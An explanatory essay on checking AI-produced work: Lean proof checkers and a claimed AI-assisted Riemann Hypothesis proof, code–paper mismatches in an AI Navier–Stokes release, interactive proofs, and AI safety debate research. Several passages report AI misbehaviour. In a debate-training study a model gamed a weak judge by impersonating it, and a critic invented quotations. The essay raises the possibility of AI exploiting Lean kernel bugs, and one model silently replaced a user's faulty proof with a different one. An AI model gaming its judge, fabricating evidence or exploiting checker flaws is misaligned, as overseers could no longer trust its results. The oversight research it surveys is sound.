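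Lean's kernel has had bugs too, as Xataka notes. The usual safeguard is a second kernel written by other people in another programming language, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Both groups might still misunderstand the rules in the same way, or the rules themselves might be inconsistent. Some newer checkers therefore come with a formal proof that they never accept a false theorem. The proof greatly reduces the risk of programming errors, but it can't remove all doubt about the logic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof that such a checker is sound must assume something the system can't prove.

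Trusting a kernel's verdict also means trusting the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code and the chip that runs it. Some Lean proofs depend on the compiler more directly because they use `native_decide`, which runs a compiled calculation and accepts the answer without having the kernel check it. noze reports that its ten results do not use it. People can guard against random hardware faults by repeating the check on different machines, since such faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong verdict twice.

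Code written to deceive is a more serious worry than random faults. A Lean file can run its own code while it compiles, so a malicious file could, for example, insert a theorem into Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, and still finish without an error. Checkers deal with this by working from an exported list of definitions and proof steps that contains no code to run. A separate program reads the list and tests every entry.

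A tool named Comparator combines several of these safeguards. The person checking a proof writes a short file that gives the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the claimed proof in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, and exports it. It then checks that the statement and all the definitions it depends on are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it sends the export to a kernel. Comparator can be run incorrectly, as a user's log on Reservoir, Lean's directory of software packages, shows. The first run went ahead without a real sandbox, under a warning in capital letters, and still ended with a message that the solution was okay. The user later set up another run on a server.

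Rute recommended Comparator in December 2025, though he thought it was "at best, in beta". By the following summer, Anthropic was calling it the standard validation tool. People had therefore relied on it for less than a year when the largest proof in history appeared.

### The Riemann Hypothesis under the four questions

Alpöge released his code on 20 November with a four-page note and no paper. According to the summary of the note in Maier (2026), *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the idea goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who proved a relative of the hypothesis by counting points on curves. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every point he wanted to count. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if it vanishes m times at each point, there can be at most d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated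 vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea for a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of X, where X measures how many numbers the argument covers.

According to Maier, the archive came in 14 parts and contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments to guide a reader. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before the release, and in the note Alpöge rejected the cynical explanation of the timing. The formal check gives the same result whatever his motives were.

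Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes the Xena blog, had posted four questions that people should ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

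The first was unusually easy to answer, because Alpöge had used the statement that was already in Mathlib. Members of the community also read the definitions by hand. A further result supports them. Robin's inequality is a claim about σ(n), the sum of the numbers that divide n:

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n) for every n above 5,040

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Mathematicians have long known that it is true exactly if the Riemann Hypothesis is. According to Maier, volunteers combined Alpöge's code with an existing formalisation to derive the inequality, and the result passed a full Comparator run. This is useful because the inequality doesn't mention the zeta function at all. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of ζ can look at a statement about divisors and logarithms instead.

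Andrew Sutherland of MIT answered the second question by compiling every file. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and then dozens of others also compiled the code, with no errors. The Mathlib files in the archive were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Sutherland also recorded a second build in a sandbox, with no network connection, which produced exactly the same export as the first.

Two tools, Comparator and a comparison function in the checker con-leche, then confirmed that the theorems were Mathlib's unaltered statements. All five main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms. One of the theorems is the Riemann Hypothesis, and the other four extend it to the family of Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that mathematicians also use the name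 "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for conjectures about much broader families, which the code does not cover.

The fourth question required the most computing. Some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, so everything depended on the kernels. Maier and HeadTopics give the results by about 22 November:

| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
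|---|---|---|
| Lean's own checker | the standard kernel | accepted every file; runs over the complete export unfinished |
| nanoda | a separate kernel in the language Rust | accepted the export |
| lean4lean | a separate kernel in Lean itself | accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| con-leche and con-ron | formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem | accepted the export |

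The raised limit is harmless, because it only determines how long the program can run before it aborts. The unfinished runs are slightly puzzling. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, and they counted Lean's kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Maier reports that the standard kernel, including its stricter "paranoid" setting, was still checking the full export the next morning. The kernel part of the official Comparator run was also unfinished, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run. The communities may have meant the earlier pass over the individual files. The discrepancy matters little because four other kernels agree, and Xataka reports that all the requirements behind Buzzard's questions were met.

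The two organisations that endorsed the certification exist to develop and promote Lean and its library, so they have an interest in Lean's reputation. But others have repeated the work. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero", and Techno-Science (2026) reports that Rubinstein's replication at Waterloo found no errors either. Anyone who still has doubts can download the export and check it on a rented computer.

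The Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. HeadTopics later reported that the institute had moved it to a new category, "Active problems". This suggests that the institute takes the proof seriously, but the requirements for the prize have not changed.

### When the code and the paper differ

Alpöge's readers have only the code to judge. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release also included a written paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) tested whether Lean had checked that paper and found that it had not, although a reader could easily assume it had.

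They start with small examples, one of which is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned code that compiled but used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had checked a valid proof of a true theorem, but the user's own proof was still wrong, and he could not have learned that from Lean's output.

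For the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues searched a fixed version of OpenAI's public code for the Lean theorems closest to particular estimates in the text. They also put their suspicions to GPT-6 Astra, which took about three minutes per estimate, and compared the written and Lean versions by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They present two mismatches in detail.

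The first concerns Lemma 8.6, in which F is a smooth function and N⁻¹F is what results from undoing a certain derivative of F. Let ‖F‖ᵣ stand for the largest value that F or any of its first r derivatives reaches. The paper and the code then contain different bounds:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. Both arguments break F into waves with frequencies k and add up their contributions. Undoing the derivative uses up one power of the frequency, so the contributions shrink like 1/(1+|k|)³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/(1+|k|)⁴ with five. In two dimensions the sum is finite as long as the power is greater than 2, so either argument works. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F, but it was still strong enough for the final theorem, since the code compiled.

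The second, larger mismatch concerns a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how fast the difference between the two solutions moves. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the code proves it differently. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare, so the code does not confirm the paper's bound.

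They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that members of the community ran the Navier–Stokes code through checkers they had built, and that it passed. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible and fits the evidence, but OpenAI had described the code as formalising the results in its paper, which include Lemma 8.6.

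The way an AI system writes Lean code makes mismatches like these likely. It drafts a translation, runs Lean and revises until Lean accepts the proof. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so nothing in this process keeps the code close to the written argument. If the written argument contains a gap, the code has to depart from it to be accepted. Translating the finished code back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that translation.

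Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method could guarantee faithful translation, because resolving every ambiguity in a mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Their claim is about all possible texts. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, just as programmers regularly show that particular programs stop.

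Torres observes that Alpöge avoided the difficulty by releasing no written proof. The difficulty will return once people write readable accounts of his argument. The certification covers only the code, so a mistake in Rubinstein's guide, for example, could go unnoticed even though the theorem is secure.

### Checking what people wrote

The same tools have also been applied to mathematics written by people, such as the Stacks Project. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started this reference work in 2005, and many mathematicians have added to it since. In November 2026 Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the whole text into Lean. According to Mehta, the agents worked in parallel within a loose structure and found many of their own tasks. The main difficulty was that results build on one another over thousands of pages, so an awkward definition in an early chapter can cause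 trouble in a much later one.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, explains that mathematicians measure the extra length of a formalisation by the de Bruijn factor, the ratio of the formal proof's length to the human one's. At 50 lines a page, the Stacks code comes to about 42 pages for every page of text. Nobody needs to read the proofs in the code, which makes its length less important. But someone does need to read the definitions and theorem statements to confirm that they match the book. This meant reading one line and the definitions under it for the Riemann Hypothesis, whereas the Stacks Project requires comparing thousands of statements with their printed versions.

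A successful formalisation therefore establishes that the formal theorems are true. If a printed proof had a small gap, the agents could have filled it without anyone noticing, just as GPT-6 Astra corrected the factorisation. The theorem would still be true, but the printed proof would need a correction. An unfaithful definition would do more harm, because every theorem that uses it would be about the wrong objects.

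Formalised results are also useful for later work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants worked eight hours a day for five days to complete a formal proof of the prime number theorem, a result more than a century old. Researchers can now reuse every lemma they wrote. Before Axiom's project, researchers checking new work in algebraic geometry had few such lemmas to build on. A bad definition affects every result built on it, but reuse also gives people more chances to notice the problem, because proofs of familiar facts will start to fail.

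### Is one machine marking another's work circular?

A check is circular if it relies on the thing it is supposed to test. Asking Claude whether its own proof is correct would come close to this. A language model produces a likely answer from patterns in its training, and whatever led it to overlook a gap when writing the proof may lead it to overlook the gap again when checking it. A confident tone or a familiar-looking argument could also sway it.

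The kernel has no such weaknesses. It applies a fixed set of rules to one step at a time and always gives the same result for the same file. Its code is short enough for a specialist to read, and people designed the rules long before Claude existed. Someone who believes that Claude makes frequent mistakes can still consistently accept the Riemann proof, because the kernel would have rejected a faulty step.

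Language models can also be useful checkers if somebody follows up on what they report. When Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's human-written draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, several people told him within about eight hours that AI models had found problems in it. Bastounis and colleagues used OpenAI's own model to look for faults in OpenAI's own release. In both cases a specialist can look up the passage and decide whether the objection holds. A model's assurance that it has found no problems is much harder to check.

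The charge of circularity still holds for parts of the process. If one AI system wrote the theorem's statement and the definitions, and another reported that they match the textbook, then no fixed rule has tested the match. Alpöge avoided this problem because people had already written the statement and the definitions. Many of OpenAI's October results lack that advantage, and when Buzzard posted his questions, nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions on many of the results.

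A mathematician's mistake will hardly ever be one that a bug in Lean's kernel lets through, but an AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it could find such a bug. Rute raised this possibility in 2025, though he said that cases of AI exploiting Lean's quirks had so far been rare. The more attempts a system makes, the less we can infer from the kernel's good record with human authors. Running the same kernel again would not help, because it would accept the same faulty step. A checker that played no part in producing the proof is a much better test, because the system had no opportunity to adapt its code to that checker's mistakes.

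## Can a weaker checker test a stronger mind without following its reasoning?

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole went to a blackboard and multiplied out the right-hand side of

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding the two factors had reportedly taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the audience could check them in an hour by multiplying carefully, without knowing how he had found them.

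### Certificates

Cole's factors are a certificate, extra data supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to check. A Lean proof is another. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. "Does this number have a factor below a billion?" is in NP, because such a factor is the certificate.

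Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. No known method for ordinary computers would recover the primes from their product in a human lifetime. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, however, so this gap is established only for known methods.

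Answers don't always come with certificates. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his test revealed no factors, so anyone who doubted him had to repeat the whole calculation. For many yes-or-no questions, only one of the two answers has a known short certificate. A coloured copy of a map can prove that three colours are enough for it, but when three are not enough, nobody knows a short certificate that would work for every such map.

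### Freivalds's test

In the late 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product AB of two matrices A and B, which are tables of numbers, without a certificate. To get the entry in row i and column j of AB, one multiplies each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adds the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each of the million entries takes 1,000 multiplications, so calculating the product directly takes a billion.

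Suppose an untrusted machine returns a table C and claims that AB = C. The checker tosses 1,000 coins and writes the results as a list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, which gives a new list of 1,000 numbers, and multiplies A by that list. Then she multiplies C by r and compares:

A(Br) = Cr ?

Each of the three steps multiplies a table by a single list and takes a million multiplications, so the test takes about 3 million. If C is right, the two sides always agree.

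A small example shows how the test works. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the machine's answer, C, has 13 instead of 12. If the coins give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) is (10, 22) and Cr is (10, 23), which exposes the error. If they give r = (1, 0), both sides come to (4, 10), because r multiplies the second column of C, which contains the error, by zero. The test catches the error for two of the four possible lists.

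A single test misses an error at most half the time, whatever the error is. If an entry in column j is wrong by some amount d, turning over the jth coin changes the gap between the two sides in that row by d, so the gap can't be zero both before and after. At least one face of the jth coin therefore exposes the error, whatever the other coins show. The chance that twenty tests with fresh coins all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, or 6 percent of the direct calculation.

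Unlike casting out nines, this test becomes more reliable when repeated, because the coin tosses are new each time. A cheat could pass reliably only if he knew where the zeros would fall, so the checker must toss her coins after the machine has committed to C. The bound then holds for both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud, whatever method the machine used to find C, and the checker never learns that method.

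### Arthur and Merlin

A checker who can also ask questions can test much more. In 1985 László Babai described such exchanges as a game between Arthur, who can flip coins but has limited time, and Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced a similar idea, the interactive proof, in the same year. A good protocol must be complete, meaning that an honest Merlin can convince Arthur of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no Merlin can convince him of a false one except with a small probability.

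One protocol deals with graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. Merlin can certify that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because two graphs with 100 dots have so many possible relabellings that the number has 158 digits. Merlin can convince Arthur as follows:

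1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. He relabels its dots at random and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin says which graph it came from.

They repeat this 20 times, and Arthur accepts only if Merlin is right every time. If the graphs differ in structure, as a hexagon differs from two separate triangles, Merlin can always tell which one Arthur relabelled. If they are isomorphic, each relabelled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so Merlin can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Greater intelligence would not help him, because the relabelled graph gives no information about how Arthur's coin landed.

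This protocol depends on hiding the coin, whereas Babai's Merlin sees every toss. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that every protocol with hidden coins has an equivalent with open coins, though the equivalent may be more complicated.

Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the questions whose answers Arthur can verify in this way are exactly those a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe. "Moderate" again means a fixed power of the question's length. The theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

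The proof translates each question into a claim about a sum, which Arthur then checks one variable at a time. Take the formula

f(x, y) = x + y + xy

If x and y can each be 0 or 1, the formula's four values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. With 100 variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values, far too many for Arthur to add. So he asks Merlin to sum over every variable except x and send the formula that remains. In the two-variable example, an honest Merlin would send 3x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5.

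Suppose Merlin claims that the total is 6. He can't send 3x + 1, because Arthur would add its two values and get 5, so he sends a false formula such as 4x + 1. Arthur now picks a random number for x, say 7. Merlin has to defend the value 29, when the true value is 22, and the procedure repeats with one fewer variable. When no variables are left, Arthur works out f himself.

Merlin avoids being caught only if Arthur happens to pick a number at which the false formula and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d numbers. With 100 variables, a degree of 3 in each and a trillion numbers to pick from, his chance is at most 300 in a trillion. Being cleverer can't raise that limit, because he has to send each formula before Arthur picks the number.

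The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem of 1992 extends this to written proofs. An author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of symbols, at places she picks at random, however long the proof is. If the claim has no valid proof of the permitted length, any text the author supplies will fail the check at least half the time.

Spot checks of an ordinary proof are nearly useless by comparison. If the 17.4-million-line Riemann proof had one bad line, someone who read 20 random lines would have about one chance in 870,000 of finding it. The rewriting works because it spreads every error over the whole text, just as two different polynomials differ almost everywhere. It also makes the proof longer. Nobody has needed to rewrite the Riemann proof, because some kernels checked every step of it in minutes.

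### What the prover and the claim must supply

All these methods require an exact claim. Freivalds's test can check whether C is the product of A and B, but not whether someone copied the right data into A and B. Arthur has no formula to evaluate when the claim is that a coating will protect a bridge for fifty years.

They can also require far more work from the prover than finding the answer did. In the example with 100 variables, Merlin has to add up 2⁹⁹ cases for each value of x to send his first formula, unless he knows a shortcut. An AI system might correctly recognise a winning Hex position from long experience but be unable to play Merlin's part, so Arthur would have no way to confirm its answer.

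Even a prover with unlimited time may have no proof that is short enough to send. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that some theorems have extremely long proofs in one system and short proofs in a stronger one. One example is the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence were false, it would have a proof shorter than that, and anyone could use that proof to derive a contradiction. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true. It can also be proved in Peano arithmetic, by checking that no text with fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it, but any proof there needs at least a googolplex symbols. The argument in this paragraph is a short proof in a stronger system, which adds the assumption that Peano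 arithmetic is consistent.

A sentence about its own proofs may seem contrived. George Boolos published a less peculiar example in 1987 in "A Curious Inference", and Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, restates it. Suppose that the number 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, the next number has it too. It follows that f(5, 5) has D, where

f(1, x) = 2x
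f(n, 1) = 2
f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

This function grows extremely fast. f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of only five twos equals a number with 19,729 digits, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

The conclusion is obvious, since every whole number has D. But first-order logic allows statements about numbers and not about sets of numbers, so a proof has to reach f(5, 5) more or less step by step. Boolos showed that in a standard first-order system the proof takes at least f(4, 4) symbols, which he considered physically impossible for any creature or device to write down. In second-order logic, which allows statements about sets, the proof takes a page or two. It defines N as the smallest set that contains 1 and, for each number in it, the next one, then shows that applying f to members of N always gives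 a member of N and that everything in N has D.

Ketland divided this argument into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified each of them quickly. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that automated provers could not solve the problem unaided, but found the necessary lemmas themselves once people had given them one or two suitable definitions.

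Lean can also express statements about sets, so it can handle Boolos's example. But Gödel's result still applies to Lean's system, as it does to any consistent system with enough arithmetic. A stronger mind might therefore have a short, correct argument that a checker can test only by adopting stronger axioms, which she would have to take on trust.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Most claims are in ordinary language and have no formula that a checker could evaluate at random numbers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using an opponent instead of random numbers. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

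In a first test, the judge was a simple program for recognising handwritten digits that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Irving and colleagues also compared debate with Arthur and Merlin. In theory, a judge who can check only NP answers directly could settle any PSPACE question by listening to two perfect debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a debate can save the judge work. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, where the code calls a library, and the first points to the library's documentation. The second replies that the company uses a different version of the library.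 The judge now has to look up only the version number, without reading the rest.

In theory, a judge needs to inspect very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s elementary parts can compute an answer, a judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about it. For a circuit with a billion parts, that is 33 bits.

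These results assume that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. He divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. His opponent has run a test like Lucas's and knows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the thousand assertions is false. But to say which one, the opponent would have to find a factor. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose unplanned in early experiments with human debaters.

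Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, shifts the burden to the side that makes the argument. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

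In the example, suppose exactly one range contains a factor and the estimator gives each assertion a 99.9 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a range at random and says the figure is too low, he is right by 0.1 points in 999 cases and wrong by 99.9 points in the other. If the score counts the size of the error, his gains and losses cancel out, so he can gain overall only by knowing where the factor is.

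Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument with a thousand essential steps may be unstable, because tiny doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments. A software author can avoid this by supplying many overlapping tests, so that no single test is essential.

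The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three of the present authors found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Experiments with debate

The theorems assume that the judge answers small questions correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a few misjudged debates can cause a large error in what an AI system learns from them. Experiments on how well judges do in practice have had varied results.

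In experiments in 2022, one or two rounds of debate about short stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same kind of questions but let judges question the debaters between turns, and found an improvement. Its judges couldn't read the story, however, so some of the benefit may have come simply from hearing the debaters quote it.

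Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges were chosen because they began with a false general belief about the subject. The judges' combined accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. That group's accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

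The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gone from 41.3 to about 50 percent. The percentages fit 38 right answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 is only seven more than a coin would give on average. Carro and colleagues found a more useful signal in the judges' confidence. When they pooled these judges with others who had read debates, those who were at least 85 percent confident afterwards were right 75 percent of the time, but these confident judgments were only about a quarter of the total.

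AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though its drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judges could see the whole problem, and the researchers knew the correct verdicts.

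In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the solver's defence alone. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones. In one of these pairings the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles on its own. The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as testimony. In the successful pairings the judge checked the objections, for example by working through an input on which the critic said the program would fail. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an objection helps a weak judge if it points to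 something specific to check and the judge checks it.

Debaters in these experiments had not been trained to persuade the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters to do so. They rewarded a model for mathematical answers that a weaker, unchanging judge accepted, and used the correct answers only to measure the model's accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

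Adding a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost, raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, and accuracy stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training is likely to end with the players fooling the judge unless someone restricts them. By contrast, the error rate of Freivalds's test stays the same however hard the other side tries.

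Adding judges doesn't reliably improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave confident judges more weight, the groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before the debate and 65.3 percent after it, the best result of any method they tried with people. But increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Repeating Freivalds's test twenty times makes it much more reliable because each run uses new random choices, whereas seven copies of one model are likely to accept the same bad argument. When seven judges using different models discussed a debate with each other, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Discussion didn't improve the accuracy of seven copies of a single model.

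## Can experiments and a track record replace checking the reasoning?

Someone who can't follow an argument can sometimes test its conclusion instead. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had no explanation to check, but they could see that their patients felt better. A source that has been right many times may also deserve some trust when it makes a new claim that no one has tested. Both methods work, within limits, for claims from AI systems.

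### An opaque source and an independent test

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know everything in it that bears on whether its result is right. The process is essentially opaque to her if no human could know all of this. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which go through far more steps than anyone can examine. A language model is opaque in a further way, because someone who read all of the billions of numbers used to calculate its answers still wouldn't know what most of them contribute.

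Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that philosophers have been too pessimistic about opaque deep learning models because they have not looked at how scientists use them. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, where people establish whether it is right. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Without having to examine the dream, chemists compared the ring with what they knew about benzene's compounds and found that it fitted.

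An opaque model can serve the same purpose as the dream. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. The network did much better than chance, which suggested an undiscovered connection, and the researchers worked out which measurements its predictions depended on most. The mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász then made a conjecture, found that it was false, and proved a corrected version. The proof doesn't use the network, so a reader can accept it without any view about how neural networks work.

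Duede's argument covers only claims that people can test independently. If an AI system offers a new explanation of why several Bronze Age kingdoms collapsed at about the same time, historians can compare it with the surviving evidence, but they can't test it by experiment. Other claims can be tested, but the results come too late, as when it takes fifty years to find out whether a coating keeps a bridge free of rust. If an engineer uses the coating now because a model recommended it, she believes the claim because the model made it. The model is then more than a source of ideas, and its opacity matters again.

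### GNoME's crystals

In materials science, machines can predict new materials faster than people can test them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million crystal structures found with DeepMind's system GNoME. All of them were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases, meaning that no combination of those compounds with the same atoms would have lower energy. When the new structures were also compared with each other, 381,000 remained stable.

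GNoME's neural networks selected promising candidates, and a standard physics calculation called density functional theory then estimated the energy of each. The calculation confirmed fewer than 6 percent of the networks' choices in the first round and more than 80 percent in the last. These figures measure how well the networks predict the calculation's results. The experimental evidence was 736 structures that other laboratories had made independently. That is encouraging, but chemists chose those compounds for their own reasons and seldom publish failed attempts, so nobody knows how many of the other predicted structures they tried and failed to make.

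In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri examined the first 250 of 2,047 entries in GNoME's online catalogue and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, contained molecules of fluorine gas inside the crystal, which they thought highly improbable at ordinary pressure. About 11 percent of the 384,870 structures in the larger database contained radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram.

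Their most common objection was about disorder. The physics calculation describes a crystal at absolute zero, with each element in its own fixed positions. In a furnace, atoms of similar elements usually swap places at random. If terbium and samarium mix this way, a structure that keeps them apart probably does not exist, and the compound that forms may be a slight variant of a known one. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the large database and matched all ten to known structures, though the known versions usually contained different elements.

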